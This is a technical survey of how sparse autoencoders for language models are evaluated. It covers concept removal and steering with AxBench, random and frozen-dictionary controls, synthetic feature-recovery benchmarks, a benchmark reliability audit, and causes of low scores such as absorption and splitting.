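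Suppose the classes are dentists and attorneys, and both probes start at 95% accuracy. Deleting the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe to 60% and the attorney probe to 90%. Deleting the attorney latents lowers the attorney probe to 65% and the dentist probe to 93%. The intended drops average 32.5 points and the unintended ones 3.5 points, so the score is the difference, 0.29. The maximum would be about 0.45 if each deletion reduced its own probe to guessing and left the other unchanged.

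SAE designs differ clearly on both tests. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs did best on both at the usual L0 values. Most other designs got worse at spurious correlation removal as their dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wider dictionaries split a concept into more latents, but larger dictionaries still did worse when more latents were deleted.

The tests provide limited evidence about causal variables. Success doesn't show that the language model uses the deleted latents, because the probe reads the edited activation directly and the model never continues its forward pass from it. Karvonen and colleagues also designed the scores to rank SAEs, not to compare them with supervised erasure methods. A fair comparison would include removing the gender probe's own direction from the activation.

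*The Signs Were Always There* provides an unsupervised alternative to the SAE, using groups of raw dimensions. On targeted probe perturbation, these groups needed a larger budget than the SAE to remove a concept. With enough groups, they removed it as cleanly as the SAE did, and at the largest budget they removed it more cleanly. This again suggests that the SAE's main advantage is needing fewer units.

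### Suppressing a concept by degrees

Deleting a unit removes everything it represents, which discards more than necessary if the unit responds to several concepts at different strengths. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compared full deletion with methods that only weaken units, applying each to SAE latents and to the model's own neurons. The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, with five datasets of labelled words or texts.

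Their own method estimates how likely it is that a unit's current value $x$ came from the target concept $c$, treating all concepts as equally common beforehand. It then reduces the value in proportion:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{\sum_{m} p(x \mid c_m)}, \qquad \tilde x = \big(1 - \pi(x)\big)\,x$$

Suppose a unit has the value 3 on a news article. The probability density of that value is 0.6 for sport, 0.2 for business, and 0.1 each for world news and science. To suppress sport, the method reduces the value by 60%, to 1.2. It doesn't change values far from the unit's average for sport, because the estimates there are unreliable.

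The researchers measured how much accuracy fell on the target concept minus how much it fell on the others:

| Method | Comparisons in which latents beat neurons |
|---|---|
| Their own method | 38 of 40 |
| AURA, which weakens units according to how well they detect the concept | 40 of 40 |
| Full deletion | 19 of 40 |

When units were fully deleted, latents and neurons performed about equally well. Latents were better only when labels also determined how much to weaken each unit. This advantage over neurons comes from combining the dictionary with detailed supervision, and the comparison doesn't include a probe's direction.

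Fereidouni and colleagues attribute the advantage to latents having more distinct values for different concepts. On one dataset with 14 classes, their measure of this, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.41 for neurons and 0.62 and 0.68 for two SAEs. However, any unit active for only one concept gets a 1. A latent active on very few texts could get that score by chance, so sparsity alone may account for part of the difference.

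### AxBench: steering towards a described concept

In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction $w$ to the activation, $h + \alpha w$, while the model generates text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared directions from SAEs and supervised methods against prompting and finetuning. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it. The supervised methods learned from 144 synthetic examples per concept.

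A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gives 0. AxBench also tested detection. The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | What it learns from labels | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
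|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Nothing | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | A small edit to activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | A small change to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | One direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by description | Nothing | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | Which latent to use | 0.917 | 0.157 |
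| Linear probe | One direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

(The difference in means is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones.)

In detection, latents chosen by description trailed the difference in means by 0.247. Choosing latents with the same labelled examples reduced the gap to 0.025, so selection accounts for about nine tenths of it. The rest may come from the dictionary. But the task was easy, since a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914.

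Better detection did not lead to better steering. Latents chosen with labels steered slightly worse than those chosen by description. Linear probes were excellent detectors but steered worst of all the methods in the table, because a probe's direction only has to separate the examples and later layers may not respond to it. SAEs steered better than probes but worse than a simple difference in means.

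Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions of the latents partly explain the SAE results. The descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. If a description is wrong, the SAE latent is used to steer towards a concept it doesn't represent, while the supervised methods learn the described concept from examples.

### The reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with labels from people. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma-2-9B and compared the posts on which each latent was often active with the tags users chose, such as "baseball". They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best latent-tag matches. They also used much sparser SAEs, with an L0 of about 10.

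On several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored around 0.6 on this model. Prompting remained better overall, but the gap mostly closed on the rating for expressing the concept alone.

Sparsity doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because SAEs with a higher L0 did about as well. Filtering out latents with little effect on the output helped only modestly. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each latent. Wu and colleagues chose it separately for each concept in AxBench, although they tried fewer values on fewer instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen incorrectly describe AxBench as using one strength for all latents.

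The comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen tested SAE steering on new concepts but used LoRA's published scores on AxBench's concepts. AxBench sampled its concepts without checking how well the SAE represented them, whereas the reply kept only the best matches between latents and tags. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they are easier and that LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The experiment shows that some latents are good steering directions for the concepts they match, but not that a researcher who starts with a concept will find such a latent. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with Llama Scope SAEs.

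One of their examples shows how little the steering score tests isolation. They asked the model to name a YouTube channel for people applying to graduate school while steering with a "dinosaur" latent. The model suggested names for a "dinosaur-themed YouTube channel", including "Jurassic Jigs". The judge gave full marks for following the instruction, although the steering had replaced the channel's subject. A RAVEL-style test would count that as a failure of isolation. The judge also scored some outputs too low, such as when it gave no credit to a "cavalry" latent that made the model write about a horse.

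### Choosing latents by what they do

In AxBench, neither descriptions nor detection scores were good guides to steering, so a latent's effect on the output might be a better one. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models. They measured steering with AxBench's method, and interpretability by whether a language model could describe a latent and then use the description to predict which texts activate it.

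The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30. This means that in about 65% of random pairs of the SAEs, ignoring ties, the more interpretable one was also better at steering. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and there was no clear relationship at an L0 of 320 or more.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection rule, which also used effects on the output. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering was about zero. A plausible reason is that the interpretability score depends on what activates a latent, while steering depends on how the latent's direction affects later layers, and an SAE learns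 the activation condition and the direction with separate weights.

Selection therefore seems to explain much of the SAEs' poor performance at steering. Choosing latents by their effect on the output helps, but choosing them by labels for the input can also work. The latents that Jørgensen and Hansen matched to tags steered almost as well without the filter for effects on the output. In AxBench, labels for the input fixed most of the detection problem but did not improve steering. One possible reason is that AxBench needed a latent for every concept, whereas the reply could drop any concept without a good match. The SAE probes of Kantamneni and colleagues used labels and many latents but still lost to logistic regression at detection.

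Nobody has yet measured how much of the steering gap would remain if the best latent were selected for each concept. That would require fixing the concepts before looking at the dictionary, choosing each latent by its effect on separate training prompts, and running LoRA and the difference in means on the same concepts. If the best latent still steered worse than those methods, the remaining gap would be due to the dictionary rather than to how latents were selected.

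## Random dictionaries, synthetic data and the reliability of the scores

A high score on the attribute test doesn't prove that an SAE's training found the variable. Some SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have over 70,000 latents for activations with only 2,304 entries, and a trained mask can swap any combination of those latents. With so many possible combinations, even random directions might score well.

### Freezing part of the dictionary

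*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* measures how well they do. The paper compares ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents keep random directions, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active.
- With a loosely constrained decoder, each direction starts out random and can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its starting point has to stay at or above 0.8.

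The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, five latents | Attribute test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 85% | 72.0% |
| Loosely constrained decoder | 79% | 72% | 72.8% |
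| Frozen encoder | 48% | 73% | 64.1% |
| Frozen decoder | 43% | 77% | 56.2% |

In single runs at L0 values of 160 and above, the trained SAEs scored 72% to 74% on the attribute test, and the frozen decoders scored 57% to 62%. The loosely constrained decoder reached 78%. According to the paper, this test cannot distinguish learned features from "random vector coverage".

Training still shapes the loosely constrained decoder, so it is not random. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and training can change where that component points. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. Training can raise this to about 0.6 without breaking the constraint.

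A group of such latents can do better still. Suppose $n$ latents all lean towards the country direction in this way, and their random parts are perpendicular to each other. The cosine similarity between their sum and the country direction is

$$\frac{0.6\,n}{\sqrt{0.36\,n^2 + 0.64\,n}}$$

which is 0.6 for one latent, 0.83 for four and 0.92 for ten. The paper calculates that a constrained latent has a chance below $10^{-315}$ of being able to line up exactly with an arbitrary feature. But the attribute test doesn't require any single latent to line up, since the mask can swap ten latents as easily as one. When sparse probing allowed only five latents, the constrained SAE was clearly worse than the trained one.

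Tightening the limit to 0.9 lowered the attribute score to 71.2%, and tightening it to 0.95 lowered the score to 68.1%. Directions that couldn't move at all scored 56.2%. A limit of 0.95 allows a component of only 0.31 perpendicular to the starting direction, but this small change raised the score by about 12 points over fixed directions. So learning raises the score, even if the learned directions are inaccurate.

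The significance tests also fit this reading. Trained SAEs did not significantly beat a restricted SAE in ten comparisons. Six of these involved the loosely constrained decoder, and the other four came from layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, where the trained SAE scored only 51%, about the same as a swap that does nothing. At layer 12, the trained SAEs significantly beat every frozen encoder and frozen decoder.

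It is less clear how far the frozen decoder is above chance. It scored 56.2%, which is 6 points above the usual do-nothing score of 50%, while the trained SAE is 22 points above. But an SAE that reconstructs poorly can cause wrong answers even without a swap. One variant of the frozen encoder explained only 11% of the variance and scored 40%. The frozen decoder's own do-nothing score is therefore probably below 50%, and its swaps may add more than 6 points. Running each SAE without a swap would measure its do-nothing score directly.

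### Why random directions failed at editing names

Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs with frozen random decoders on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Unlike in the attribute test, these SAEs were much worse than fully trained ones at changing a name or the order of the names. Three differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

The most likely explanation is the number of latents each test can change. Makelov and colleagues exchanged only a few, and warn that editing is trivial if activations are dense sums of random features and a researcher can change many of them. The mask in the attribute test can swap all of the roughly 160 latents active on each input. In 2,304 dimensions, even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with the change an edit requires. A single latent would then account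 for less than 1% of the squared length of that change, so a random dictionary needs many latents to make the edit.

The greedy search is more forgiving than a fixed mask and should help a random dictionary, so how the latents were chosen probably isn't the reason.

Dictionary size doesn't explain the failure either. The ordinary task-trained SAEs had 1,024 latents for each attention head's 64 dimensions, or 16 per dimension, compared with 32 in the attribute test. But random directions are closer to a given target in a space with fewer dimensions. The closest of 1,024 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with the target, enough to account for 16% of the target's squared length.

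The two experiments also used different models, tasks and scores, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. Running the attribute test on frozen decoders with a limit of, say, 20 latents would be a direct check. If the number of latents is the explanation, the frozen decoders should fall to their do-nothing score while a good trained SAE stays well above it.

### Data with known features

Frozen controls show whether training helped, but not whether the learned features are the right ones. Researchers can test that by creating activations from features they choose.

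*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests SAEs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation is the sum of about 20 of these features at varying strengths. The SAEs have 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of features and the approximate number active in each activation.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A BatchTopK SAE had latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, top-k, recovered 99.9% of the features.

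In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but top-k recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most common. If language-model SAEs behave similarly, they would be more likely to have latents for France than for Mongolia. Researchers could check this by reporting attribute scores separately for frequently and rarely mentioned countries.

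However, the synthetic task packs 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude. With 20 features active, the others add noise of about 0.45 to any feature's reading, compared with a typical strength of 1. Dozens of the 3,180 inactive features would have higher readings than a typical active one, even if the encoder used the exact feature directions. The success of top-k shows that recovery was possible, but the low rates may partly reflect an unusually hard problem.

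*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and less crowded test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. By the same calculation, its noise is about half as large. Its features are also related in ways that resemble real concepts. Many form trees in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and features with the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird" under "animal", exclude each other. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that language models have more features than any SAE has latents.

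They matched each latent to the closest true feature and measured how well its activity predicted that feature. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations averaged 0.974 over the 4,096 most common features. Non-linear features therefore can't fully explain the gap between SAE probes and ordinary probes in language models, because the gap also appears here, where every feature is a linear direction.

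Good reconstruction was again a poor guide to whether an SAE had found the true features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed even better while their features got worse, because they had learned to exploit the overlaps between features. BeFOND, which has the highest attribute score of any dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, also infers its latents in repeated steps, so a version with frozen directions would be a particularly useful control.

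Synthetic benchmarks don't establish which SAE design is best. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also ran its four designs on SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka had the lowest feature recovery. The two papers used different training settings and measures of recovery, and either difference could have reversed the ranking. Top-k's success didn't carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where restricted top-k SAEs were still competitive with fully trained ones.

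### An audit of the benchmark

Chanin tested whether the scores in SAEBench, the suite that includes the attribute test for Gemma-2-2B, can reliably rank SAEs. Chanin measured how much the scores vary for the same SAE, and checked whether they distinguish between different SAEs and match the ground truth on synthetic data.

To measure noise, Chanin evaluated one SAE five times and calculated the smallest difference between two single evaluations that would be significant at the 95% level. If the standard deviation is $s$, this is

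$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor of 2.78 is larger than the usual 1.96 because five evaluations give only a rough estimate of $s$. The threshold is 0.4 points for the disentanglement score but 7.5 points for the cause score, so a researcher who compares two SAEs by one cause score each could easily pick the wrong one.

A score can have low noise on one SAE and still be unable to compare training methods. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka designs, each with three random seeds, and scored them repeatedly during training. Differences between designs accounted for only 25% of the variance in the disentanglement score, while differences between seeds accounted for 26% and changes between checkpoints for 49%. This was still one of the better results, since only 7 of the 34 scores clearly detected differences between the designs, and four of those were basic training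 statistics such as reconstruction error. For the cause score, differences between designs accounted for 2% of the variance, and a different design scored best with each seed.

Two of the suite's tests, both of which delete latents to remove a concept, failed badly. When targeted probe perturbation deleted 10 latents, its scores had almost no correlation with how well an SAE matched the true features of SynthSAEBench. For spurious correlation removal, the rank correlation was 0.65 with 10 deleted latents but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse when 500 were deleted. Even with 10 deletions, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 deletions, scores on both tests also fell as SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained for longer. One possible reason is that a good dictionary needs far fewer than 500 latents for one concept, so deleting 500 removes useful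 latents as well.

Chanin recommends against using either test. This weakens the earlier evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are best at removing concepts and that groups of raw dimensions can remove them as well as SAEs can. Sparse probing did better, especially a version with 113 datasets. The attribute test needs a language model that answers questions, so nobody could check it against known features in this way.

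Chanin also damaged a Gemma Scope SAE on purpose, either by shuffling its decoder directions among the latents or by replacing all its weights with random ones:

| Test | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 85.8% | 85.7% | 74.4% |
| Predicting activity from descriptions | 79.0% | 79.0% | 69.4% |
| Attribute test | 69.7% | 29.0% | 29.1% |

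Shuffling the decoder doesn't affect sparse probing or descriptions, because both depend only on when latents are active. Neither can therefore show that a latent has the right direction. For the same reason, an SAE with a frozen decoder is the wrong control for sparse probing, since its encoder is fully trained. An SAE with a frozen encoder is more appropriate.

The attribute test easily detects both kinds of damage, but this is an easy requirement to meet. The score of 29% is far below the 50% for doing nothing, which suggests that the damaged reconstructions destroyed most of the model's knowledge about the city. Beating a shuffled decoder shows that the SAE can reconstruct activations. A frozen decoder is a stronger control because its encoder has learned to use the random directions.

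### Directions that match but are never active

In synthetic tests, researchers often count a feature as recovered if some latent points in nearly the same direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested whether these latents also have the right effect. The experiment used a small network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and then reconstructs them. The network represented 22 features and dropped the other 10.

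Bal trained one good and one deliberately poor top-k SAE on the compressed activations. For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent whose direction was closest to the feature's, activated only that feature, and set the latent to zero. In the poor SAE, zeroing the latent had no effect for 17 features (77%) because the matched latent was never active.

The abstract describes these 77% as features that met a standard threshold, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But the 17 were the closest matches, and Bal identifies only one as meeting the threshold, at 0.92. A rerun with more controlled training gives a better estimate. In the poor SAE, 18 features met the threshold, and 3 of those had inactive latents. In the good SAE, all 22 met it, and 2 had inactive latents. Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts with a lower threshold of 0.5. Only 7 met it, and 1 of those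 had an inactive latent.

All five failures in the rerun have the same cause. The network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE used a single latent for each pair. Suppose the latent and the first feature both point along (1, 0), and the second feature points along (−1, 0). Bal's measure ignores the sign of the cosine similarity, so the latent matches both features perfectly. But a latent can't have negative strength, so it is active only for the first feature. In an interchange intervention from the first feature to the second, the latent would drop from 1 to 0 and never reach −1.

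Pushing the activation along the latent's negative direction produced the second feature, with very little effect on the others. A latent can therefore work for steering even if it fails for swapping. Researchers who compare latents with a DAS direction should keep the sign of the cosine similarity and check that the latent is active when the concept is present. Keeping the sign would have ruled out all five of these matches.

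### What synthetic results say about language models

Synthetic data can disprove general claims, such as that good reconstruction guarantees feature recovery. It can also show that a benchmark is flawed, since a score that ranks a perfect dictionary below imperfect ones does not measure feature recovery.

Recovery rates are much harder to transfer to real models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that conclusions from toy models depend on the assumed inputs and on what counts as recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. They argue that an SAE design that fails on SynthSAEBench is unlikely to work on a real model, because the synthetic features are all linear. This follows only if the synthetic data is no harder than real activations in other ways, such as how much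 the features overlap.

SynthSAEBench also has no later layers that use its features, so it can't test whether swapping a latent changes one answer and leaves the others alone. Networks trained to carry out a known algorithm, such as GPT-2 Small on the logic task, could help test this. Researchers would know which variables the task requires, though they would still have to check how the network computes them.

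### Controls to report

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training restricted SAEs with the same data and settings as the SAE under test. In a test of causal variables, each restricted SAE also needs its own trained mask and the same limit on the number of latents. If there is only enough compute for one more SAE, the one with a frozen decoder is the most useful, because it keeps the dictionary's size and a trained encoder but removes the learned directions.

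| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Each SAE's score with no swap | How much of the score comes from reconstruction |
| Frozen decoder | Whether learned directions improve the swaps |
| Frozen encoder | Whether learning when latents are active improves the swaps |
| Decoders constrained to cosine similarities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 | How accurate the learned directions need to be |
| Random latents from the trained SAE, equally many and equally active | Whether it matters which latents the mask selects |
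| All of the above with 1, 5, 20 and unlimited latents | Whether a few latents carry the variable |
| Several training seeds, with several mask seeds for each | Whether a difference between SAEs is larger than the noise |
| Signed cosine similarity with the DAS direction, and how often the latent is active | Whether a latent that matches the direction also responds to the variable |

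## Diagnosing a low score

Suppose an SAE scores no better than its random controls. Six problems could be responsible, and some of them lie outside the dictionary. They are listed here roughly from the cheapest to check to the most expensive:

| Possible cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer or token | Supervised methods do badly too | Run DAS at other layers and tokens |
| Information lost in reconstruction | Wrong answers even with no swap | Run DAS on the SAE's reconstructions |
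| Splitting | The score climbs as the test allows more latents | Plot the score against the number of latents |
| Absorption | Failures cluster on a few values, such as India | Look for a specific latent that is active where the general one is silent |
| Occlusion | Latents exist for one variable but not for another at the same site | Shrink the stronger variable and retrain the SAE |
| Latents for operations | Swaps change nothing, but deletions break the task | Delete the latents that are active on nearly every prompt |

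### The wrong layer or token

A network can move a variable to a different token from the one a researcher is testing. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word and deleted latents at the word's own token. After layer 17 the deletions had little effect, because attention had already copied the letter to the last token. Researchers need to check for this with an intervention, because a probe might still detect the letter at the word's token.

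The effect of deleting a latent also depends on its layer. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting latents that respond to a single word with deleting other, similarly active latents, at 208 combinations of model, SAE family and layer. In 178 of them, deleting the single-word latents lowered the model's logit for that word significantly more. In Gemma-2-2B, the effect was 13 to 30 times larger in the last quarter of the layers than in the first quarter.

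Deleting latents in early layers instead disrupted the layers that followed, causing 4 to 16 times as much total disruption as deleting late ones. Some of that difference is probably because early layers have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has on average seven to nine times as many as one in the last quarter. Still, a small effect on the output is weak evidence that the network ignores an early latent. A fair test compares the latent's effect with that of random latents from the same layer.

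The SAE family may also matter. After a latent was deleted from a Llama Scope SAE, the word stayed close to its old rank among the model's predictions 96% to 98% of the time, as if other latents had made up for the missing one. For Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62% to 71%. Such redundancy would lower the score on a test limited to a few latents. The Llama Scope figures come from Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, so the difference could be due to the language model, although the abstract presents it as a contrast on the same base model. Cho and colleagues sensibly advise repeating the deletion test whenever one switches to another SAE family.

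### Information lost in reconstruction

An SAE computes its reconstruction from the activation, so the reconstruction can hold less information than the activation but never more. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason classifiers trained on latents perform worse than those trained on activations.

Running the model with no swap shows whether the SAE has lost something, but not whether it has lost the variable under test. A more specific check is to train DAS using only the reconstructed part of each activation:

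$$\tilde h = h_b + W^\top W(\hat h_s - \hat h_b)$$

When DAS is run on the SAE's reconstructions, the base keeps its reconstruction error, so the rest of its activation stays intact. If DAS works on the original activations but fails on the reconstructions, the SAE has dropped the variable, and no choice of latents can recover it. If DAS works on both, the variable is in the reconstruction and the problem is how the latents divide it up.

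### Splitting

Splitting means that several latents share what a person would call one concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example that an SAE may have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. This need not be a problem for a causal test, since a mask can swap all three latents together.

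In the name-completion task, the order of the two names has only two values, so two latents would be enough to represent it. Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the task used ten or more. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with the same name order, the sets barely overlapped, and nothing obvious distinguished one set from another.

Overfitting doesn't fully explain this splitting, because SAEs trained with other random seeds or on other data split the order variable in ways that were more similar than chance. The loss itself may favour splitting. Makelov and colleagues built a toy dataset in which activations form two round clouds, one for each value of a variable. An SAE with enough suitably random latents had a lower loss than one with a single latent per cloud, whatever the sparsity penalty and even with unlimited data, probably because the extra latents also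 capture where a point lies within its cloud.

To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of the split. In one Gemma Scope SAE, they found separate latents for words starting with "l" and words starting with "L".

The rule can miss the worst cases. If 100 latents each cover a different 1% of the examples without error, the first has an F1 score of 0.020 and the first two together have 0.039. The gain is below 0.03, so the rule stops at one latent. Plotting the whole curve is safer, as is using causal sparse distillation, which measures how much of a DAS subspace's effect a given number of latents can reproduce.

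The size of a trained mask is not a good measure of splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) trained masks for a city's country on three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each. The masks selected 2,828 latents from a top-k SAE, 3,654 from a Matryoshka SAE and 12,900 from an ordinary one. But 59% of the latents selected from the top-k SAE had a measurable effect in fewer than eight of the contexts tested, so the mask may have included many of them unnecessarily.

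### Absorption

Absorption affects pairs of concepts where one implies the other. Every Indian city is in Asia, so an SAE with one latent for India and one for Asia would activate both on Mumbai. It can activate one fewer latent if the India latent also carries the Asia direction and the Asia latent stays inactive on Indian cities.

Suppose Asia and India have perpendicular directions $a$ and $i$, each of length 1. An Indian city has the activation $a + i$, and other Asian cities have just $a$. Take 100 Asian cities, 40 of them Indian:

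| Dictionary | Latents active on an Indian city | Latents active on another Asian city | Total over 100 cities | Total of latent strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for Asia, one for India | 2 | 1 | 140 | 140 |
| One for "Asia except India", one for "India and Asia" | 1 | 1 | 100 | 117 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every city perfectly. The second has fewer active latents and a smaller L1 penalty, because a single latent along $a + i$ needs a strength of only $\sqrt 2$. The encoder can easily implement the second dictionary if the Asia latent reads the activation along $a - i$, which gives 1 for most Asian cities and 0 for Indian ones.

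Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment with four features. When all four were independent, the SAE learned each one correctly. When one feature could appear only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

They also found a clear case in Gemma-2-2B. A latent at layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. This second latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Deleting it damaged the model's answer far more than deleting any other latent. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, deleting the latent no longer had a significant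 effect.

Absorption is more harmful than splitting in a swap test, because a larger mask can't repair it. Suppose the base is Mumbai, the source is Paris, and we want to change the country but keep the continent. Turning off the India latent also removes Asia. Swapping the Asia latent does nothing, because it is inactive on Mumbai due to absorption and inactive on Paris because Paris is in Europe. No choice of latents to swap gives a French city in Asia, even though a swap along $i$ would have worked.

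Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption with a probe, using first letters as the concepts. They train a probe for each letter and find the main latents for it, allowing for splits. Let $p$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let $f_j$ and $w_j$ be a latent's strength and direction. On a word that the probe classifies correctly, but where the main latents contribute less along $p$ than the activation contains, the score is

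$$\frac{\sum_{j \in \text{absorbing}} f_j\, w_j \cdot p}{\sum_{j \in \text{absorbing}} f_j\, w_j \cdot p + \sum_{j \in \text{main}} f_j\, w_j \cdot p}$$

Other correctly classified words score 0, and the final figure is the average. For Mumbai in the second dictionary, the Asia latent contributes 0 and the India latent contributes 1, so the score is 1. If the Asia latent were weakly active and contributed 0.6, leaving 0.4 to the India latent, the score would be 0.4.

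The original version by Chanin and colleagues stopped at layer 17 because it required a deletion to affect the output. This version works at every layer, but it no longer shows that the network uses the absorbed information. With the default settings, any other latent that contributes a positive amount along $p$ counts as absorbing, even if the overlap is accidental. A researcher can check a suspected latent by deleting it, as in the "short" example.

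Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed absorption, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser ones. This may partly explain why attribute scores for Gemma-2-2B rise with L0.

### Occlusion

Sometimes an SAE has good latents for one variable and almost none for another at the same site. Makelov and colleagues saw this in the queries of one name mover head, which contain both the indirect object and the subject. The two have similar importance, since removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, SAEs learned latents for many of the indirect objects and few of the subjects.

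The supervised vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. To test whether this difference was the cause, the researchers subtracted a fraction of each indirect-object vector from the activations and trained new SAEs on the result. The more they subtracted, the more subject names got their own latents. A toy dataset of random vectors with the same lengths behaved similarly.

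Small differences in vector length can matter, probably because the reconstruction error is squared. Leaving out a vector of length 1 adds 1 to the error and leaving out one of length 1.1 adds 1.21, so a vector that is 10% longer adds 21% more error. These amounts don't depend on how much the network uses the variable.

Comparing the lengths of the supervised vectors is a quick first check. If the missing variable has shorter vectors, shrinking the stronger variable's vectors and retraining the autoencoder can confirm that this is the cause.

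### Latents for operations

Hoang and colleagues argue that some latents represent an operation, such as copying, rather than a concept. They call these latents pointer-like and latents for stored facts value-like. In one of their tasks, the prompt contains a random sequence of words and later repeats part of it, and Gemma-2-2B has to output the word that came next the first time. Other tasks involve labelling groups of words, applying rules about invented words, and translating.

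Each task had between 4 and 78 latents, depending on the SAE, that were active on at least 90% of the examples, whatever the words were. Deleting these latents always hurt performance more than deleting the same number of random latents with similar activity, but the size of the effect varied widely. In the labelling task, deleting nine latents of the top-k SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while deleting nine random ones cut it to 94%. In the copying task, deleting five latents of the ordinary SAE cut accuracy only to 96%.

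A swap test could miss such latents. If the base and the source both require copying, a copying latent has about the same strength on both, so swapping it changes little and its mask entry gets almost no training signal. Testing the operation as a variable requires pairs that differ in operation, such as a translation prompt as the base and a copying prompt as the source.

None of these latents was among those selected for a city's country. The selection rules probably explain some of this, because a latent active on nearly every prompt is unlikely to differ much between countries. This doesn't show that the whole dictionary divides into facts and operations.

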